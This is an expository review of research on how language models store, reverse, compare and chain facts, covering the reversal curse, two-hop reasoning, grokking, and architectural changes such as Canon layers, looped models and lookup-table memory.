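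Their interventions changed only attention, and the layer-copying experiments changed it only at the last token of the prompt. The interventions could therefore detect competition during extraction, but they could not show whether the feed-forward layers had already added both universities to the state at the person's name. Restoring or replacing that state in the two copies of each model would test this.

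## Reversing, comparing and chaining stored facts

A model that can answer "When was Anya Forger born?" has stored what it needs to answer several other questions, such as whether she was born in an even-numbered month, whether her birth month comes later in the year than Sabrina's, and who was born on October 2, 1996. In Part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (2023, published at ICLR in 2025), Allen-Zhu and Li tried such questions on models trained on bioS, their set of invented biographies. The models were bad at most of them unless they first wrote down the relevant fact, and they almost never identified a person from a birth date.

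For the questions about months and majors, the researchers used a model trained on five reworded and reordered biographies per person. It could retrieve nearly all birth dates and 98% of majors, so missing facts can't explain its failures. As in the earlier experiments, they fine-tuned it on questions about some of the people and tested it on the others.

### Part of a fact, or two facts at once

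Retrieval is the simplest task, but even that can fail if the question asks for only part of a fact. The biographies give dates in the American format, as in "October 2, 1996". Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model may produce Anya's full birth date correctly and still fail when asked only for the year. The model that gave nearly all full birth dates correctly was right 82.3% of the time when asked only for the day of the month. It had apparently learned to predict the later parts of a date partly from the earlier ones.

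The order of facts in the training data also mattered when a question asked for two of them. In some versions of the data, the employer always came before the work city, which depends on it. Models trained on these biographies did almost perfectly when asked for Anya's employer and then her work city, but much worse when asked for the city first. Models trained on biographies with the sentences in random order could answer in either order.

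### Classifying and comparing

In the next two tasks, a model has to work out an answer from the facts it retrieves. Classification questions ask, for example, whether Anya was born in an even month. Comparison questions ask whether her birth month comes later in the year than Sabrina's. Allen-Zhu and Li also gave each of the 100 majors an arbitrary "luckiness" score from 0 to 99. Anya's major, Communications, scored 28, and Sabrina's, Music, scored 99. The model had to learn these scores from the fine-tuning questions.

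They trained one version of the model on questions followed directly by the answer. In another version, half of the training answers first stated the relevant facts, as in "October; September. No." In the test, a special token instructed this second version either to write the facts first or to answer directly. These are the accuracies in per cent after fine-tuning on 50,000 people:

| Question | Guessing | Trained without written facts | Trained with them, answering directly | Trained with them, writing them first |
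|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the birth month even? | 50.0 | 95.3 | 97.5 | 99.5 |
| Whose birth month is later? | 54.2 | 85.6 | 86.7 | 99.0 |
| Luckiness of the major, modulo 5 | 20.0 | 31.6 | 34.2 | 99.3 |
| Whose major is luckier? | 50.5 | 53.9 | 55.0 | 99.6 |
| Difference in luckiness | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 98.4 |

The model learned which months are even, but very slowly for a rule with only 12 cases. After training on 10,000 people, it was right 75.9% of the time. On questions about majors, it learned little unless it wrote the majors down before answering. Practice at writing down the facts hardly helped when the model had to answer directly, and neither did fine-tuning it beforehand on simple questions such as "What is Anya's birth date?"

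When the model did write the facts, its accuracy depended mainly on whether it wrote the right ones. After training on 10,000 people, it stated the birth month correctly 91.0% of the time. If it always classified the month correctly after stating the right one, and guessed otherwise, it would score 91.0 + 9.0 × 0.5 = 95.5%, close to the 94.2% it achieved.

Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that models need written steps, known as chain of thought, both in training and in use. The table directly supports the need for them in use. They are also needed in training because a small model that has read only biographies and short answers has never learned to write them. GPT-4 could write them on request without special fine-tuning.

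The paper's full data show that retrieving the major is not the only difficulty. When asked for the exact luckiness score, which amounts to a new name for each major, the model answered correctly 91.7% of the time without writing the major. When asked for the same score modulo 5, it answered correctly 31.6% of the time, possibly because an exact score identifies one major in each training example, while a score modulo 5 leaves 20 candidates and so gives the model much less information.

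More data helped with some questions. The researchers trained a larger model on biographies of 5 million people and fine-tuned it on questions about 2.5 million of them. Its accuracy at ranking majors was 69.7%, up from 51.4% with 50,000 people, although the researchers describe this result as barely better than guessing. That description fits subtraction better, where accuracy was still 1.2%.

The problem is specific to facts stored in the weights. GPT-4 could tell whether two small numbers in the prompt had an even sum without writing out the sum, but it did worse with dates it had to recall. In tests from 2023, Allen-Zhu and Li asked it whether one person from Wikipedia was born before another and told it to answer only yes or no. It was right 71.1% of the time for people born between 1900 and 1950, but 52.3% for those born between 1900 and 1910, where guessing would score 54.5%. It could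 give 99% of the birth dates when asked directly.

They suggest that GPT-4's accuracy depended on how many relevant examples it had seen in training. But a rough idea of when two people lived is often enough to order them if they were born decades apart, though rarely if they were born in the same decade. The test therefore doesn't show that GPT-4 compared any dates. It is also three years old, so it is weak evidence about current models.

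### From the date back to the name

In the last task, inverse search, the model must name a person from their attributes. Allen-Zhu and Li tried ten versions. In the hardest, the model must give the person's full name from only a birth date, such as October 2, 1996. Since there are 100,000 people and only 67,200 possible dates, even a model with perfect knowledge would get this right only about half the time. In the easiest, the model gets all six attributes and must give only the first name.

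Accuracy was close to zero on every version of the inverse search, even when the researchers mixed questions with biographies from the start of training, and when they used larger models and 50 times as many people. Accuracy improved only when they changed the biographies. The models could find some of the people when some attributes came before the first mention of the name, as in a text ending "The person's name is Anya Briar Forger". But then the question follows the order of the training text, so it is no longer an inverse search.

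In one version of the original data, every sentence began with the full name and the sentences came in random order. Anya's name therefore often came right after her birth date, but the models still failed. This is probably because her name had already appeared at the start of the biography, so the models could copy it from there without having to predict it from the date.

GPT-4 had the same difficulty in 2023. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, it produced the next sentence 65.9% of the time and the previous one 0.8% of the time. It did better with Bible verses, because it could write down the number of the given verse, subtract one, and recall the verse with the resulting number. Each of these steps follows a direction that is common in the training text.

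### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found the same failure independently, in models that had already trained on a large general corpus. They invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" and fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 of them with the name first and 30 others with the description first. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings that kept the same order. These are the results for the largest model, with 175 billion parameters:

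| Order in the training text | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is lower than the 96.7% partly because matching a whole description exactly is harder than matching a name. In the reverse direction, the models hadn't learned anything measurable. In each of 12 runs across four model sizes, Berglund and colleagues found no significant difference between the probability of the correct name and that of a random name from the training data.

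The researchers tried to remove the effect by including a third group of facts in both orders in the training data, so that the models could learn that facts are reversible. Neither this nor a dataset more than ten times as large helped the models reverse the other facts. However, the models could reverse a statement without trouble if it was in the prompt.

"The Reversal Curse" also tested GPT-4 on the parents of 1,000 celebrities. GPT-4 named the parent 79% of the time (for example, Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother). Given a parent it had named, it named the child 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurs in GPT-4's training data, and OpenAI may have trained it not to discuss private individuals. Llama-1 models without such training showed the same gap.

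### Why the link runs one way

The cause is fairly easy to see in the training loss. For the sentence "Anya Forger was born on October 2, 1996", the part of the loss that concerns the date is

−log P(October 2, 1996 | Anya Forger was born on).

When a model trains on a sentence that gives Anya Forger's name and then her birth date, lowering the loss on the date makes the date more probable after the name. The loss on the name depends only on the text before it, which doesn't mention the date. No term in the loss contains P(Anya Forger | October 2, 1996), so training on this sentence never raises that probability directly. Berglund and colleagues call the update "myopic". It may change the model's representation of Anya to include her birth date, but nothing in the loss favors adding Anya to the representation of the date.

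The associative memories from the section on capacity have the same property. Storing Anya's birth date adds the matrix u_date e_Anyaᵀ. Multiplying it by Anya's input vector gives the date, because e_Anya · e_Anya = 1. Multiplying it by the date's input vector gives a vector close to zero, because the two input vectors are nearly at right angles. Answering the reverse question requires a second matrix, u_Anya e_dateᵀ, which training on this sentence doesn't add.

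The information itself isn't missing. By Bayes' rule,

P(name | date) ∝ P(date | name) P(name),

so a program could run the model on all 100,000 names and pick the one that makes October 2, 1996 most probable. The model just doesn't carry out such a search when it predicts the next token.

Nothing in the network favours names over dates, either. *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) cites experiments in which models trained from scratch on completely reversed text learned about as well as models trained on normal text. A model trained only on reversed biographies could presumably give Anya's name from her birth date but not her birth date from her name.

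### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to include the reverse order in the training data. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest having a language model rewrite documents so that some attributes come before the name. Other researchers train on text with the word order reversed. Adding a reversed copy of every document doubles the amount of text, so with a fixed training budget the model would see each original about half as often, and models store less knowledge when they see it fewer times. Reversing only a sample of the documents doesn't get around this problem, because in the GPT-3 experiment, seeing some facts in both orders didn't help with the rest.

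Another approach changes the training objective. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) introduced a fine-tuning method called BICO, which raised the accuracy of Llama models on one reversal task by about 70 percentage points. The method applies to facts learned during fine-tuning, so it wouldn't fix what the model had already learned in one direction. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) studies models that learn by filling in hidden tokens anywhere in a text. Switching to such a model means replacing the usual left-to-right training.

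In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) compared several of these objectives on four reversal benchmarks. The objectives worked only if training explicitly made the model predict the entity that answers the reverse question. For Anya, this means sometimes hiding her name and leaving the date visible. Linear probes and distances between hidden states suggested that the models had stored the two directions as separate entries rather than as one fact that can be read either way. If that is right, the model has to store many facts twice. The evidence is correlational, though, and Coda-Forno and colleagues describe their study of the mechanism as minimal.

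In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose a much smaller change to the training data. They add sentences of the form "The name of Alice is Alice" and leave the facts in one order. They prove that with this addition, even a one-layer transformer can infer "Bob's wife is Alice" from "Alice's husband is Bob". This directly challenges Allen-Zhu and Li's claim that inverse search is a fundamental limitation of left-to-right models. But husband and wife is a very regular pair of relations, and a proof for one layer doesn't show how well the method works in a large model trained on varied text.

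A search tool can also avoid the reverse question without changing the model. It can find a document that mentions October 2, 1996 and put it in the prompt, and models can easily reverse a statement that is in the prompt. This requires a collection of documents and a search for each question. Allen-Zhu and Li also suggest adding line numbers to important documents, which would let models use the trick GPT-4 used with Bible verses.

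### Two facts in a row

To answer some questions, a model has to use one stored fact to find another. If it has never read the answer to "Where is Anya's employer based?", it has to recall that Anya works for Meta Platforms and then that Meta Platforms is in Menlo Park. Researchers call this a two-hop question, and they call the entity that links the two facts, here Meta Platforms, the bridge.

Testing this on natural facts is difficult because a model may answer correctly without using the bridge. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could easily guess the answer, the United States, because the actress and the country appear together in so many texts. The paper therefore excludes questions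 whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in the training data.

Invented facts avoid this problem. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports fine-tuning Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on such facts, then asking them two-hop questions to answer without writing out intermediate steps. The models failed when both facts were invented, but could succeed when one was invented and the other was a real fact they had already learned.

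### Learning to chain facts after very long training

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, asked whether a transformer can learn to chain stored facts. They generated 2,000 entities with 20 random facts each, then trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on all 40,000 facts and on a large sample of two-hop facts derived from 95% of them. The other 5% appeared in training only as single facts.

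After about 14,000 steps, the model had learned more than 99% of its training data, but its accuracy on new two-hop questions had not exceeded 9.2%. With about 50 times as much training, that accuracy rose to almost 100%. This delayed success, called grokking, also occurred in the experiments on English questions. The model improved only on new combinations of facts from the 95%, and its accuracy on questions that chained the remaining facts was still zero after 2 million steps.

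The delay depended on the ratio of two-hop to single-hop facts in the training data. With 18 two-hop facts for each single-hop fact, the model reached 96.7% accuracy on new questions before it had finished learning the training data. Increasing the number of entities while keeping the ratio fixed made no real difference.

To see what had changed inside the model, Wang and colleagues used activation patching, with hidden states from a slightly different question, and checked which tokens each hidden state favoured. For a question given as the three tokens "Anya", "employer" and "headquarters", the trained model would work like this:

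1. The layers up to layer 5 retrieve "Meta Platforms" and store it at the position of "employer". They also carry "headquarters" forward at its own position.
2. The layers above combine the two and retrieve "Menlo Park".

The bridge was already present at layer 5 at the start of the long delay but had little effect on the answer. Its effect grew during the delay. Wang and colleagues infer that the model at first memorised the answer to each training question separately and only gradually learned to do the second lookup.

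They explain the change by how much each method has to store. If there are nine two-hop facts for every single fact, memorising everything takes ten entries per single fact. The two-step method needs at most two, because it keeps one copy of each fact in the lower layers for the first lookup and another in the upper layers for the second. Weight decay, a standard part of training that keeps weights small, favours the method that stores less in the long run. Consistent with this explanation, stronger weight decay shortened the delay.

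The need for two copies also explains the failure on the remaining 5% of facts. A transformer runs its layers once, in order, so the upper layers can't look up facts stored in the lower ones. Training puts a fact into the upper layers only if some training examples require it as a second step. If the training data gives Meta Platforms' location, Menlo Park, only as a separate statement, that fact is stored in the lower layers, which have already run by the time the model identifies the employer.

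The results were different when Wang and colleagues trained models to compare two entities' values for an attribute. After a similar delay, these models could compare entities that had never appeared in a training comparison. They attribute the difference to how the two circuits store and use facts. A model comparing Anya's age with Sabrina's doesn't need one age to find the other, so the same lower layers can retrieve both at once. One copy of each fact is therefore enough, and the upper layers only have to compare the two ages.

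This result limits what the biography experiments can prove. Allen-Zhu and Li call the weakness at comparison inherent to language models, but they fine-tuned pretrained models for 50,000 steps, training only small additions to frozen weights. The other transformers learned to compare facts without writing out intermediate steps when they were trained from scratch on facts and comparisons together for much longer. The weakness therefore seems to come from a common way of training rather than from transformers themselves. But few facts in natural text appear in so many derived statements, so such training data may be rare in practice.

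The account of grokking also has critics. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports that models followed the same reasoning path on familiar kinds of data before and after the delay, and that a model can grok without forming the two-step circuit or form the circuit without grokking. Its experiments used a transformer that repeats the same layers, so they don't directly contradict the findings for ordinary transformers. Repeating layers is also an obvious remedy for the storage problem, since both lookups can use the same copy of a fact.

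### When the second lookup comes too late

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for the same two steps in models trained on natural text. They built 82,020 questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. For each model, they dropped the questions it could still answer without the song title or without the words "the performer of". They then compared questions that the model answered correctly with ones it got wrong even though it answered correctly when asked for each fact separately.

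To find out when each entity became available, they took a hidden state from one layer and inserted it into another prompt, which lists names followed by short descriptions. If the model continued with a description of John Lennon, they counted him as present in that state. They looked for the bridge at the last token of "Imagine" and for the answer at the last token of the prompt. The table gives the average layer at which each first appeared:

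| Model | Layers | Bridge, correct answers | Bridge, wrong answers | Final answer, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 |

The bridge appeared before the answer, as in the small transformer. However, the method found the bridge in only 41% to 78% of cases, so some answers may have come about another way.

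Biran and colleagues suspected that models fail when they identify the bridge so late that the remaining layers no longer hold the fact they need. The averages support this only weakly, because the bridge appeared later for wrong answers in four of the six models they tested but slightly earlier in the other two.

Back-patching was a better test. The researchers copied a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same position, then let the model continue. This put the bridge, once identified, back below the layers that might hold the second fact. For up to 66% of the questions the model had answered wrongly, at least one pair of layers produced the right answer. This is an upper limit on the accuracy of a usable method, because the researchers picked the best pair for each question after seeing the results, and a model with 32 layers has nearly 500 pairs. The result does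 show that these models often had what they needed to answer the question, but their layers were in the wrong order for using it.

Other evidence is consistent with this. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews studies in which models retrieved the bridge correctly but the higher layers often did not use it. The same mechanism might explain why Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o succeeded with one natural fact, because a well-known fact has probably appeared in enough different contexts for the model to have stored it in several layers. But *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether large models handle each hop in its own group of layers, so the order may be less clear in them than in small models.

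Writing out the intermediate steps avoids the problem. Once a model has written "Anya works for Meta Platforms", the employer's name is part of the text, and the second lookup can start from the first layer. This probably also explains why writing down the birth month helps so much, since the model can then classify or compare a month that is already in the text.

Ordinary pretraining seems to give models little practice at taking two reasoning steps without writing out the first. Allen-Zhu tested models pretrained on web text and put the facts in the prompt, so the models didn't have to recall them. He gave them the birth years of three people, told them that each person in a second group of three was born in the same year as someone in the first group, and asked for the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing scores 33.3%. Transformers with 8 billion parameters reached about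 50% after training on a trillion tokens, but most of that gain over guessing disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text. Changing the wording of the prompt or the format of the answer didn't help.

### Reinforcement learning and written chains

A model that writes out its steps still has to find the right ones. Developers often train for this with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own solutions, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful solutions more probable. Researchers disagree about whether this can teach a model new skills or only makes it more likely to use skills it already has. Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, studied the question with invented biographies, so they knew what the model had learned beforehand.

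The test's questions take two to five steps and require the model both to recall facts from training and to read new facts in the prompt. For example, the prompt might state who has become chief editor of a magazine, and the question might ask for the occupation of her business partner, whom the model has to remember. The test has three levels. Some questions use a sequence of relations that the model has practised, but apply it to other people. Others combine familiar relations in a new sequence. The hardest include a relation that has never appeared in any training question.

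Cheng and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model in several ways. Supervised training means that it learned from solutions supplied by the researchers. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Training | Practised sequence | New sequence | New relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, each skill separately | 35.2 | 28.2 | 24.1 |
| Supervised, combined questions only | 90.3 | 76.3 | 18.4 |
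| Supervised, separate and combined questions mixed | 80.1 | 62.9 | 43.3 |
| Supervised on each skill, then reinforcement learning on 12,800 combined questions | 73.1 | 60.9 | 50.9 |

The model trained only on combined questions scored highest on familiar sequences but lowest on new relations. Learning the two skills separately wasn't enough either, but then adding reinforcement learning doubled accuracy on new relations.

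A model trained with reinforcement learning after supervised training on combined questions averaged 31.5% accuracy on new relations over three runs, compared with 48.8% for the model that had learned the separate skills first. A Llama model with about a billion parameters showed the same pattern, with lower accuracies of 17.1% and 36.9% respectively.

Cheng and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning had created an ability or only amplified one by letting each model try every question up to 512 times and counting it as solved if any attempt was right. If the ability already existed, the model from before reinforcement learning should match its later version given enough attempts. The model trained on combined questions did so after about 32 attempts, but the model trained on separate skills never did. They conclude that reinforcement learning creates new ways of combining facts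 when a model has the separate skills, and otherwise only amplifies what is there.

The test can't fully support the first half of that conclusion, because it can't reliably distinguish a missing ability from a very rare one. If a model had a 1 in 10,000 chance of writing the right solution, 512 attempts would find it only about 5% of the time. Reinforcement learning may also be less essential than they suggest. Mixing the three kinds of question in supervised training raised accuracy on new relations from 18.4% to 43.3%, most of the way to 50.9%. They acknowledge that supervised training can generalise with a careful mixture of data. The importance of learning the separate skills is better supported, because it holds for both kinds of training.

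The remaining mistakes also changed. After supervised training on the separate skills, 86% of the errors came from facts in the prompt, and the first mistake was usually near the beginning of the chain. After reinforcement learning, the model was much better at connecting the steps, and 70% of the errors came from failing to recall a fact stored in its weights, usually near the end of the chain.

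## What changes when the architecture changes

Chaining two stored facts is hard partly because an ordinary transformer runs its layers only once, in order. In Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (2025), Allen-Zhu tested how much such design choices matter by training different types of model from scratch on five artificial tasks, with the same examples in the same order.

### Five tasks

| Task | What the model has to do | What it tests |
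|---|---|---|
| Depo | Follow up to 8 or 16 links through a shuffled list | Depth of reasoning |
| Brevo | List everything an item depends on, directly or indirectly | Breadth of reasoning |
| Capo | Learn invented biographies from 100 exposures each | Fact capacity |
| Mano | Calculate nested expressions modulo 23 | Manipulation of stored facts |
| Lano | Write valid strings from cfg3f and two grammars with longer strings | Nested structure |

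In Depo, the prompt might contain the links C→A, A→D, B→C and D→B. If the question is which item comes third after A, the model must output C without writing D and B first. In Mano, "+ × 4 6 − 3 5" means (4 × 6) + (3 − 5), or 22. To evaluate it, the model needs facts that it has to learn during training, namely the addition, subtraction and multiplication tables modulo 23.

Capo uses 100 exposures because the differences between architectures shrink after 1,000 exposures. All models get the same limited number of training steps, so Allen-Zhu interprets a failure as slow learning rather than as proof that an architecture can't do the task.

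### Passing information one step along

Suppose a text contains "Anya Princeton" and later "Anya" again, and the model should then output "Princeton". The hidden state at the first "Anya" can't include "Princeton", because a decoder can't attend to later tokens. One attention layer therefore has to copy "Anya" into the state at "Princeton". A second layer can then find that state from the later "Anya" and retrieve "Princeton".

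The first of these layers compares each position with all earlier ones just to move information by one token, which Allen-Zhu considers overkill. When he trained models to copy 500 tokens, a one-layer transformer needed hidden states of at least 128 numbers, while a two-layer one needed only 16.

A Canon layer makes the short move directly. It adds a weighted sum of the current hidden state and the three before it:

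h′_t = h_t + w₀ ⊙ h_t + w₁ ⊙ h_(t−1) + w₂ ⊙ h_(t−2) + w₃ ⊙ h_(t−3)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry. The model learns the four weight vectors and uses the same ones at every position. Positions before the start of the text count as zero.

Take three tokens with hidden states (2, 1), (0, 4) and (1, 3), and let w₀ = (0, 0), w₁ = (1, 0.5) and w₂ = (0.5, −1). The third state becomes

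(1, 3) + (1 × 0, 0.5 × 4) + (0.5 × 2, −1 × 1) = (2, 4).

It now holds some information about both earlier tokens, and this required no attention. With a Canon layer, the one-layer transformer could also copy 500 tokens with hidden states of 16 numbers.

Allen-Zhu inserted Canon layers at four places in each block: before and inside attention, and before and inside the feed-forward layer. In a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, this increased the parameter count by less than 0.45%. Several earlier architectures contained a similar short convolution, usually in only one place.

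### What transformers gain

On the version of Depo with up to eight links, a transformer with rotary position encoding was almost always wrong when it had to follow only four. With Canon layers, it was right more than half the time when following all eight. The layers also let it handle expressions about 30% longer on Mano and store 10% to 15% more information on Capo. The gain on Lano was smaller, and the hardest grammar remained difficult.

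On Brevo, the benefit depended heavily on the size of the model. These are the percentages of completely correct lists:

| Layers | Hidden state size | 70 items, without Canon | 70 items, with Canon | 110 items, without Canon | 110 items, with Canon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 512 | 42 | 84 | 12 | 26 |
| 12 | 512 | 89 | 90 | 40 | 54 |
| 8 | 768 | 64 | 88 | 10 | 45 |
| 12 | 768 | 92 | 92 | 53 | 65 |

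With 70 items, Canon layers helped the eight-layer models about as much as four extra layers would have, but hardly helped the 12-layer models. Canon layers and depth can therefore partly replace each other.

Transformers without position encoding scored close to zero on these tasks. Adding Canon layers raised them to about the level of rotary models with Canon layers, except on Lano, where long distances matter more. The best combination used Canon layers and applied rotary encoding to only a quarter of the dimensions.

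Models with Canon layers follow two to four times as many links as models without them, and saving one attention layer can't explain this improvement. Putting Canon layers in only the first block gave a small part of it. In some runs, models with and without Canon layers learned to follow one link equally fast and differed only on longer chains.

Allen-Zhu proposes that lower layers have to keep adjusting while higher layers learn to build on them, and that Canon layers speed up this adjustment by giving the training signal a short path back to earlier tokens. The learning curves fit this explanation, but he left out analyses of the models' internals, so it remains a hypothesis.

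### Models with a fixed-size memory

In ordinary attention, the amount of computation grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention and state-space models avoid this by compressing the text so far into a memory of fixed size. Gated Linear Attention (GLA) updates a matrix at each token:

W_t = α_t W_(t−1) + v_t k_tᵀ

This is the same sum of outer products as in the section on capacity, but it stores the current text instead of facts from training. The factor α_t lets old entries fade. Gated DeltaNet (GDN) also removes some of what the matrix already holds for a key before writing a new value.

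With Canon layers, GLA could follow four links instead of one and handle twice the breadth on Brevo. It then matched or outperformed Mamba2, a state-space model. Mamba2 already contains a short convolution, and when Allen-Zhu removed it, Mamba2 fell to the level of GLA without Canon layers. Much of Mamba2's apparent advantage therefore came from the convolution rather than its state-space design. GDN gained least from Canon layers.

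Once all the models had Canon layers, the fixed-memory models stored about 40% more facts on Capo than transformers did, but transformers followed two to four times as many links. The fixed-memory models had enough memory to hold the links. In one version of Depo, the list of links contained less than 1,700 bits, while the 12 layers of a Mamba2 model carried forward a total of about 1.2 million numbers. But the models made mistakes when writing to this memory and reading from it, and the mistakes accumulated. A model that followed each link correctly 95% of the time would get a chain of eight right only 66% of the time.

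### Running the same layers several times

A looped language model sends the output of its last layer back into its first and runs the whole stack again. This adds computation without adding weights. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained looped models called Ouro on 7.7 trillion tokens. With four passes, the 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameter models matched ordinary models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on most benchmarks.

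Those ordinary models came from other developers and had different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of looping. For a controlled test, Zhu and colleagues trained small models on versions of Capo and Mano. On Capo, after 1,000 exposures, models with one pass and with four both stored about two bits per parameter. The results on Mano were very different. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the longest expressions in each of three versions of the task:

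| Distinct layers | Passes | 10 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 21.5 | 8.4 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 98.1 | 96.3 | 78.0 |
| 3 | 1 | 75.4 | 29.8 | 11.0 |
| 3 | 4 | 97.9 | 95.8 | 92.2 |
| 6 | 1 | 84.7 | 59.5 | 20.0 |
| 6 | 2 | 93.4 | 88.5 | 35.1 |
| 12 | 1 | 93.6 | 94.4 | 34.8 |

Looping always helped when the number of parameters stayed the same. Looped models also usually beat the 12-layer model, which does the same amount of computation with more weights, but six layers run twice did worse than that model on 16 operations. Small gaps may be due to chance, since the 12-layer model scored slightly higher on 16 operations than on 10.

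Mano suits looped models because it requires very little storage. The three tables have 1,587 entries of about 4.5 bits each, which would fit in fewer than 4,000 parameters at two bits per parameter. Two layers have ample room for that but too few steps to work through a nested expression.

Zhu and colleagues also tested questions that chain three stored facts. Looped models needed fewer training examples than ordinary models with the same number of parameters, and learned faster from the same examples. This fits the earlier argument that a model with repeated layers needs only one copy of each fact.

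Storage and computation are therefore separate resources, at least in these small models. The number of weights limits how many facts a model can hold, and the number of passes affects what it can do with them before it outputs a token. Extra passes eventually stop helping. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, the smaller Ouro model scored 41.2% after one pass, 67.5% after the four it was trained to use, and 64.5% after eight.

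### A lookup table for common phrases

The opposite experiment is to add storage that needs almost no computation. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, does this with a module called Engram. At every position, Engram looks up vectors for the last two tokens and for the last three in a very large table. At "Wales" in "Princess of Wales", for example, it would look up "of Wales" and "Princess of Wales".

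There are too many possible phrases for each to have its own row, so a fixed formula, a hash function, assigns phrases to rows, and some phrases share one. Engram uses eight such functions for each phrase length to reduce the damage from sharing. It joins the vectors it finds into one vector e and compares this with the hidden state h:

α = σ(h · W_K e / √d)

Here h and W_K e are first rescaled to a standard size, d is the number of entries in h, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. The module passes α W_V e through a short convolution, much like a Canon layer, and adds the result to the hidden state. If the phrase doesn't fit the context, α can be close to zero.

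Cheng and colleagues compared this with a mixture-of-experts model of the same total size, 26.7 billion parameters, and the same amount of computation per token. They replaced 17 of the 72 selectable experts in each layer with a 5.7-billion-parameter table and trained both models on 262 billion tokens:

| Benchmark | Experts only | Experts and table |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA (facts about entities) | 19.2 | 19.4 |
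| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 50.9 | 55.9 |

The gains were smallest on plain factual recall, where a memory might be expected to help most. Both models had the same number of parameters, so there is no strong reason to expect one to store many more facts. The table seems to have helped mainly by taking over work from the early layers.

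An ordinary model needs several layers to combine the words of a name into a representation of what it refers to. In an earlier study that Cheng and colleagues cite, the state at the end of "Diana, Princess of Wales" first represented a country, then a royal title, and only at layer 6 the right person. In the model with the table, the states at the ends of names after layer 5 were most similar to the states after about layer 12 in the model without the table. The model with the table therefore has more layers left for other processing.

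The researchers also switched off the table in the trained model. The model kept 29% to 44% of its scores on factual benchmarks, but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the prompt. They conclude that the table is the main store of factual knowledge.

That conclusion is too strong. Switching off the table would do the same damage if the table only identified the name and later layers supplied the facts, because those layers would no longer receive the person's identity. The model was also never trained without the table, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. Training probes on the retrieved vectors alone would show whether those vectors contain a person's attributes or only help identify the person.

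The table can't replace the other layers. With total size and computation fixed, the loss was lowest when the table received 20% to 25% of the parameters that are inactive for any given token, and it rose with larger shares. But a table adds little running time, because the rows needed depend only on the tokens and the computer can fetch them in advance from ordinary memory. Adding a table of 100 billion parameters this way slowed text generation by at most 2.8%. Cheng and colleagues also mention STEM and L3, two other designs from 2026 that add capacity through very large tables.

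### Do small tasks predict the better architecture?

Allen-Zhu suggests that artificial tasks may predict how architectures will perform as training data improves. He checked some of his results on models with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens of natural text:

| Result on the artificial tasks | On natural text |
|---|---|
| Canon layers bring transformers without position encoding up to rotary ones | Same |
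| Canon layers bring GLA up to Mamba2 or above | Same |
| Mamba2 without its convolution falls to the level of GLA | Same |
| Transformers retrieve information more reliably than fixed-memory models | Same |
| Canon layers greatly improve rotary transformers | No clear difference |
| GDN without its convolution fails at Mano and Lano | Hardly any effect |

Changing only the random seed moved scores by one to four points on many benchmarks and by up to nine on one, which could easily have hidden a modest real difference. The advantage for rotary transformers did appear in the larger runs described in the first section.

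This is a good record for predicting which of two designs is better, but a much weaker one for predicting how much better, because even the largest of those models failed at two-step questions, while small ones learned to follow many links on Depo. Failed predictions are also hard to count against the method if a difference that doesn't show up on natural text can always be blamed on noise or poor data. The GDN result may be one such failure, or it may disappear with more training.

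The looped models provide some outside support. Zhu and colleagues report that extra passes improved scores on the reasoning-heavy parts of existing benchmarks much more than on the knowledge-heavy parts, as the results on Capo and Mano would suggest. But the researchers used the artificial tasks to explain an advantage they had already observed. A stricter test would be to publish a ranking of many architectures based on small tasks, then train all of them at scale, including those ranked near the bottom.
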